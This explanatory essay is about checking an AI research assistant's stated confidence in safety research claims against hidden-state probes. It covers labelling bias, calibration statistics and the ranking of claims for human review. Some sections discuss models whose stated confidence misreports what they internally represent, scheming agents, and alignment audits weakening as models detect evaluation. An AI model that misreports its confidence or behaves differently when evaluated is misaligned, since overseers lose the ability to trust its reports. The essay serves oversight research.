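The best protection against selection bias is to draw a random sample from all the claims an AI makes and test every claim in it, including the dull ones. If that is too expensive, one can give each claim a known probability of selection and weight its label by one over that probability. This corrects the bias on average, provided every kind of claim had some chance of selection. Failed experiments also need to be recorded, because leaving them out is another form of selection.

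### When a replication gives the wrong label

A replication can fail although the claim is true, or succeed although it is false. If p is the share of claims that are true, and replications succeed for 80 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones, the share that replicates is

r = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)

Claims in a group where 90 percent are true will then replicate only 72.5 percent of the time. A mapping fitted to these labels predicts replication, and it understates the probability that well-supported claims are true. Under these illustrative error rates, the 52 percent of claims that replicated in the first round of the challenge would correspond to about 63 percent true claims. The bias can also go the other way, because a false causal claim can replicate every time if the original study and the replication share the same confounded design.

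The label also depends on how one defines success. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse data for 169 SCORE studies in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. In most cases this tests whether a result follows from the original data (reproduction), not whether it holds in new data (replication). Claude reached the original conclusion in 80 percent of studies, but its effect size was within 0.2 standard deviations of the original in only 50 percent, and within 0.05 in 24 percent. Mappings fitted to these three labels would give very different probabilities for the same claims.

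Automated reanalysis could make labelling much cheaper, but analysts may label the same claim differently. In 82 studies that both Claude and human researchers reanalysed, the correlation between their effect sizes was only 0.11. Some of the disagreement may reflect different but defensible choices of method.

A claim is much easier to label if it is made specific before testing, such as "This change will raise accuracy by at least one point on this test set" rather than "this method improves reasoning". Noisy experiments also need repeating. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, and many changes were so small that their direction may have depended on how the data were split. But when two models each implemented a separate set of 66 ideas, their results were nearly the same for 58 of them.

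### Claims that settle quickly

Claims that settle early can have a different base rate from those that settle later. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. It can resolve early only if the answer is yes, since a no can't be confirmed until 2036. They found that early resolution gave away the answer to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10 percent in another.

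One success settles a research claim that some method can succeed, while failures leave room for another attempt, so true claims of this kind tend to be settled sooner. Suppose 50 of 100 such claims are true, and within a year researchers settle 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. The labelled claims are then 80 percent true, and a mapping fitted on them will be overconfident about the rest, of which 20 percent are true. A single counterexample can refute a claim that something always holds, so the early labels for those claims will include too many false ones.

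Claims that can be settled quickly also tend to be cheaper and simpler to test. Bansal and colleagues stopped every run after 15 minutes, whereas a claim about how a safety method affects a large model may take months to test. A probe could be well calibrated on claims tested in short experiments and poorly calibrated on those that take months. The collection should include some slow claims, even if only a few, and report their results separately.

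Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions whose possible answers could all have been verified by the time of the evaluation. For research claims, one can set a deadline for each claim when the AI makes it, then wait until that deadline before using any of the group of claims that share it. Fitting the mapping on earlier groups and testing it on later ones gives a realistic check for changes over time. The replicability challenge worked this way, and its third round revealed a loss of calibration that a random split of the earlier claims would have missed.

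Splitting by date cannot label claims that are still unsettled at the deadline, but one can calculate how much they might matter. If 20 percent of the claims in a score group are unsettled and 60 percent of the settled ones are true, then between 48 and 68 percent of the whole group are true, depending on how many of the unsettled claims are true.

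## Checking an AI's stated confidence in a safety research claim

Suppose an AI research assistant reports that a new fine-tuning method makes a language model less sycophantic, and gives this claim a probability of 0.90. A probe trained and calibrated on trivia gives it 0.55. This gap of 0.35 is not enough to conclude that the AI is exaggerating, because the trivia probe for Qwen3-14B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.4 on mathematics problems. Comparing the two probabilities makes sense only after checking the claim, the probe's ranking and the calibration mapping.

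These checks require the model's hidden states, which text-only interfaces don't provide, as Xi and colleagues note. The procedure is therefore mainly for AI developers, outside evaluators with special access and people who use open models.

### Fixing the claim and the two numbers

The team should first write down a version of the claim that an experiment can settle, such as "this method makes Qwen3.5-2B give in to a user's false belief at least 10 percentage points less often on this test set, averaged over five training runs". *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. For each one, Anthropic specifies a behaviour and a model to test. For hallucination, for example, it tests whether Llama-3.2-3B makes claims that a provided source does not support.

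An AI's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between these formats were low, from −0.07 to 0.25, so a team should use the same wording for every claim.

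It is safer to save the hidden state for the probe when the AI first makes a claim, because a score taken after the AI has defended the claim in an argument may partly reflect that defence. *Not One Belief* (2026) froze a probe for Qwen2.5-7B after the model's first answer and tracked its score as the user replied. The score moved with the answer the model kept.

### Testing and refitting on local claims

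The next step needs local claims, which are settled claims of the same kind from the same AI. Suppose the team has 60, chosen without regard to their outcomes, and 40 held while 20 failed. If the probe's AUROC on these claims is 0.70, its 95 percent interval is roughly 0.57 to 0.83, so the probe almost certainly ranks them better than chance. If the interval had included 0.5, the team should have replaced the probe's probabilities with the best available estimate, which would have been the base rate of 0.67 for every claim.

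The probe should also outperform signals that are easier to compute on the same claims. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text transfers at least as well as hidden-state probes.

With 60 labels, the team can refit the mapping's intercept, and perhaps its slope. It should also count what happened to claims with scores close to the new one, because this count doesn't depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Suppose there are 12 such claims and 9 of them held, a rate of 0.75. For a rate r among n independent claims, the Wilson interval is

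[r + z²/(2n) ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Here it runs from 0.47 to 0.91.

### Comparing 0.90 with 0.55

Both the AI's 0.90 and the trivia mapping's 0.55 lie inside this interval, so it doesn't establish the apparent contradiction between them. The 12 claims also provide little evidence for one number over the other. Exactly 9 of 12 claims would hold 9.2 percent of the time if the true rate were 0.55, and 8.5 percent of the time if it were 0.90.

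The interval also assumes that the 12 outcomes are independent. If the claims came from four projects with three claims each, and outcomes within a project had a correlation of 0.5, the 12 outcomes would provide only as much information as 6 independent ones. The interval would then be about 0.36 to 0.94.

More labels could rule out both numbers. If 30 of 40 similar claims had held, the interval would be 0.60 to 0.86, so the trivia mapping would be too low for this group and 0.90 would be too high as an average. The AI's 0.90 could still be reasonable for this claim, since the AI may have information that distinguishes the claim from others with the same probe score.

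To judge the AI's 0.90, the team therefore also needs to know how often local claims hold when the AI gives them about 0.90. In the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues, Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 70 percent of the time when it stated a confidence of 0.93, and 44 percent of the time when it stated 0.75. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that models from six AI companies gave 72 percent of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100. That figure shows that high confidence doesn't rule out error, but it isn't the error rate of confident answers, which also depends on how many right answers had high confidence.

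Whether the team should use the estimate depends on the decision. If the team would build on the claim only at a probability of at least 0.8, it should test the claim or wait for more labels, because the interval from 0.47 to 0.91 includes values on both sides of that threshold. If a probability of 0.4 were enough to justify a small follow-up experiment, the team could go ahead, because the whole interval is above 0.4. The team should not use the estimate if the new claim's score is outside the range of the labelled claims' scores, or if the AI has had further training since it produced the labelled claims.

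### Base rates within AI research

Even within AI research, local labels from one kind of work may be misleading for another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. Two of the figures below, for answering technical questions and for building environments to train and evaluate models, come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian news site iXBT. The last column shows what a probability of 0.8, calibrated on monitoring tasks, becomes after the odds correction for a new base rate, assuming pure label shift.

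| Task | Success rate | What a 0.8 from monitoring would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.80 |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 0.73 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 0.36 |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% | 0.30 |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% | 0.26 |

These are success rates for tasks, not the share of research claims that are true, but an agent's report that it has finished a task is also a claim that someone can check. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people have to correct. The 29 percent success rate for building environments is especially relevant to safety research, which often needs new evaluations. A mapping fitted on an agent's reports from monitoring tasks would probably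 greatly overestimate the chance that a new evaluation works.

Base rates also change quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Under label shift alone, a confidence of 0.8 that was calibrated in March would have corresponded to about 0.92 in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The old mapping would be out of date whether the rise came from better performance or different tasks. The corrected figures only show how large the problem could be and don't replace new labels.

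### How well the two signals agree

A probe's score and a model's stated confidence can disagree so much that a single mismatch is unremarkable. Ghosh and colleagues compared them in 30 settings, testing each of the five Qwen2.5 models on three levels of factual questions and three levels of mathematics. Across the settings with usable data, the rank correlation between the raw stated confidence and the probe's score was only 0.086.

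This near-zero correlation is not good evidence that the models misreport what they know. The probe used by Ghosh and colleagues predicts whether ten sampled answers to a question will disagree with one another, not whether an answer is right. The models' stated confidence also barely varied, with 87 percent of the values at 90 or above. When Ghosh and colleagues calibrated both signals separately in each setting, the correlation rose to 0.83, but mostly because some settings were harder than others. A team should therefore compare calibrated signals within one kind of claim.

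The models' choices provide better evidence that the stated numbers are too high. In the format that let a model answer or pass, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and passing earned 0. Answering has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that is 90 percent sure should always answer. Yet when models stated a confidence of at least 90 percent, they passed 27 percent of the time.

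Ghosh and colleagues also compared the calibrated signals on 842 questions that had all three. The models answered 28 percent of these correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (verbal labels) | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The stated confidence and the probe have nearly the same ECE, but the probe separates right answers from wrong ones better. Agreement between answers separates them better still, but takes about ten times as much compute. The questions come from ten settings of different difficulty, so part of this separation probably comes from distinguishing easy settings from hard ones.

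Probes also tend to outperform stated confidence in other studies of open models. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes had just over half the calibration error of stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning, and their AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which probes had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.59 for a probe, compared with 0.62 for calibrated token probabilities.

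A stronger model's stated confidence can also be a very poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on identifying an author's age. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were significantly more confident when they were wrong. The task is unusual, but the results show why a team can't assume that a capable model's stated confidence of 0.90 is informative in a new domain.

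### Misreporting or a bad mapping

A mismatch that remains after recalibration could mean that the AI's stated confidence does not reflect information it has. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for this explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual share of correct answers. The direction for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence, with a cosine below 0.04.

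Miao and Ungar then changed the hidden states along the confidence direction to move the stated confidence towards the probe's calibrated estimate. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. This is strong evidence that the hidden states contained useful information that the stated confidence did not reflect. But they could grade every answer and fit the correction on similar questions, which is impossible for most open research claims.

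An AI can misreport in this sense without intending to deceive. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.89. The model's cut-off for answering yes was in the wrong place. Choosing a new cut-off using only other types of argument raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. An AI that gives nearly every research claim a confidence of 0.90 may have a similar problem, which a team could partly correct without a probe.

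The alternative explanation is that the probe or its mapping is wrong. The mapping from trivia may give probabilities that are too high or too low for research claims, or the probe may detect something that doesn't determine whether the claim holds. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. Their probes detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether an error would lead to a wrong final answer. In research, a probe could likewise respond to a faulty number in a log even if that number doesn't affect the conclusion.

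The model may also contain no answer for a probe to recover. Villuri and colleagues gave a model descriptions of long paths through a grid and asked whether a stated end point was correct. The model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe's scores had 0.58, so the model had apparently not computed the answer. A score of 0.55 for an untested research claim might likewise mean that the model has not computed whether the claim is true.

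In the worked example, refitting moved the estimate from 0.55 to 0.75, which suggests that the mapping accounts for much of the gap, although 12 claims are too few to be sure. Two ways to look for misreporting are to ask the AI about the same claim in a new session where it has no reason to please anyone, and to remove the main experimental result from the prompt. If the stated confidence stays at 0.90 without that result, it probably doesn't depend much on the evidence the AI cites.

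A model's written reasoning does not reliably reflect changes in its stated confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles from their forecasting prompts, the stated probability changed by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, but in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's score moved in the same direction as the forecast in 79 percent of those 107 cases. A probe can therefore help detect an influence that is missing from the written reasoning, even when the probe's probabilities are not calibrated.

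If a developer has trained the AI on probe scores, agreement between its stated confidence and the probe's score is much weaker evidence. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence in a model's sampled answers with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the model's base version on the edited answers. For Qwen3-14B, this reduced the average ECE of the stated confidence on unfamiliar factual datasets from 0.542 to 0.113. But the model may also learn the probe's mistakes, which would make the same probe a poor independent check.

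### Claims about future systems

A quick experiment can determine whether a method reduces sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, but not whether the same method will keep a much more capable AI honest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its benchmarks are only proxies for misalignment in real use, and that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The paper also does not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

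Claims about future systems have no local labels. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers can't safely put an advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to judge its alignment from indirect evidence such as honesty tests and probes. The paper describes the goal as a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming, and says human judgement is systematically flawed on several of the tasks involved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* identifies the lack of ground truth as the central difficulty in overseeing systems smarter than their overseers.

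Accurate probabilities for the individual parts of a safety argument don't solve this problem, because they don't show how often the parts fail together. Suppose four tests each miss a dangerous model 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all four miss it once in 10,000 cases, but if the same flaw causes every miss, all four miss it once in 10. AI agents that share weights and training data are particularly likely to make related mistakes, according to the same paper.

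Once a model exists, earlier claims about it can provide some labels. But according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new capabilities that the company can't predict and may not be testing for. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less reliable as models become more aware of being evaluated. So a mapping that worked for the last generation of models could easily fail for the next.

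It is best not to give a probe-based probability for such a claim. The team can still calibrate the parts that experiments settle, and separately state the assumption that those results will hold for a future system. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about the overall problem. He suggests that AI could do large amounts of alignment research that experiments or formal methods can check, and that this could help people safely automate the more conceptual work. If so, calibrated probabilities for checkable claims would still be valuable, even though they wouldn't apply to the conceptual claims.

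### Ranking claims for human review

A team with too few labels to calibrate a probe's probabilities can still use its scores to decide which claims people should check first, as long as false claims tend to score lower than true ones. Even a moderate ability to rank claims helps. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are false and reviewers have time to check 20. If they pick claims at random, they will check 6 false ones on average. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, the 20 lowest-scoring claims will include about 8 false ones at an AUROC of 0.6 and about 12 at an AUROC of 0.75.

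If the AI gives almost every claim a confidence of 0.90, ranking claims by the gap between stated confidence and probe score produces almost the same order as ranking them by probe score alone. A team can use its labelled claims to check whether stated confidence improves the ranking. The ranking should cover separate claims rather than competing explanations of one result, because probes are weak at choosing between answers to the same question.

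Reviewers who check only the claims ranked lowest by the probe would miss errors that the AI consistently endorses and the probe scores highly, which may be the most dangerous ones. Ranking by score alone also ignores how much harm an error would cause. A claim that has a 0.9 probability of being true and would cause 10 units of harm if false has an expected harm of 1. That is more than the 0.8 for a claim that has a 0.6 probability of being true and would cause 2 units of harm if false. If the first probability should have been 0.95, that claim's expected harm would be only 0.5 and the order would reverse. Reviewers who want to account for harm need roughly calibrated probabilities, or should at least check every claim that would be very harmful if false, whatever its score.

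A sensible compromise is to choose some claims at random. In the example with an AUROC of 0.75, reviewers could check the 15 lowest-scoring claims and 5 random ones from the other 85. They would find about 11 false claims instead of 12, a small loss in exchange for some chance of catching high-scoring errors. Each of the 5 would also count as 17 claims when the team refits the mapping with weights. After 12 such batches, the team would have labels for 60 randomly chosen claims that it would otherwise have accepted unchecked.
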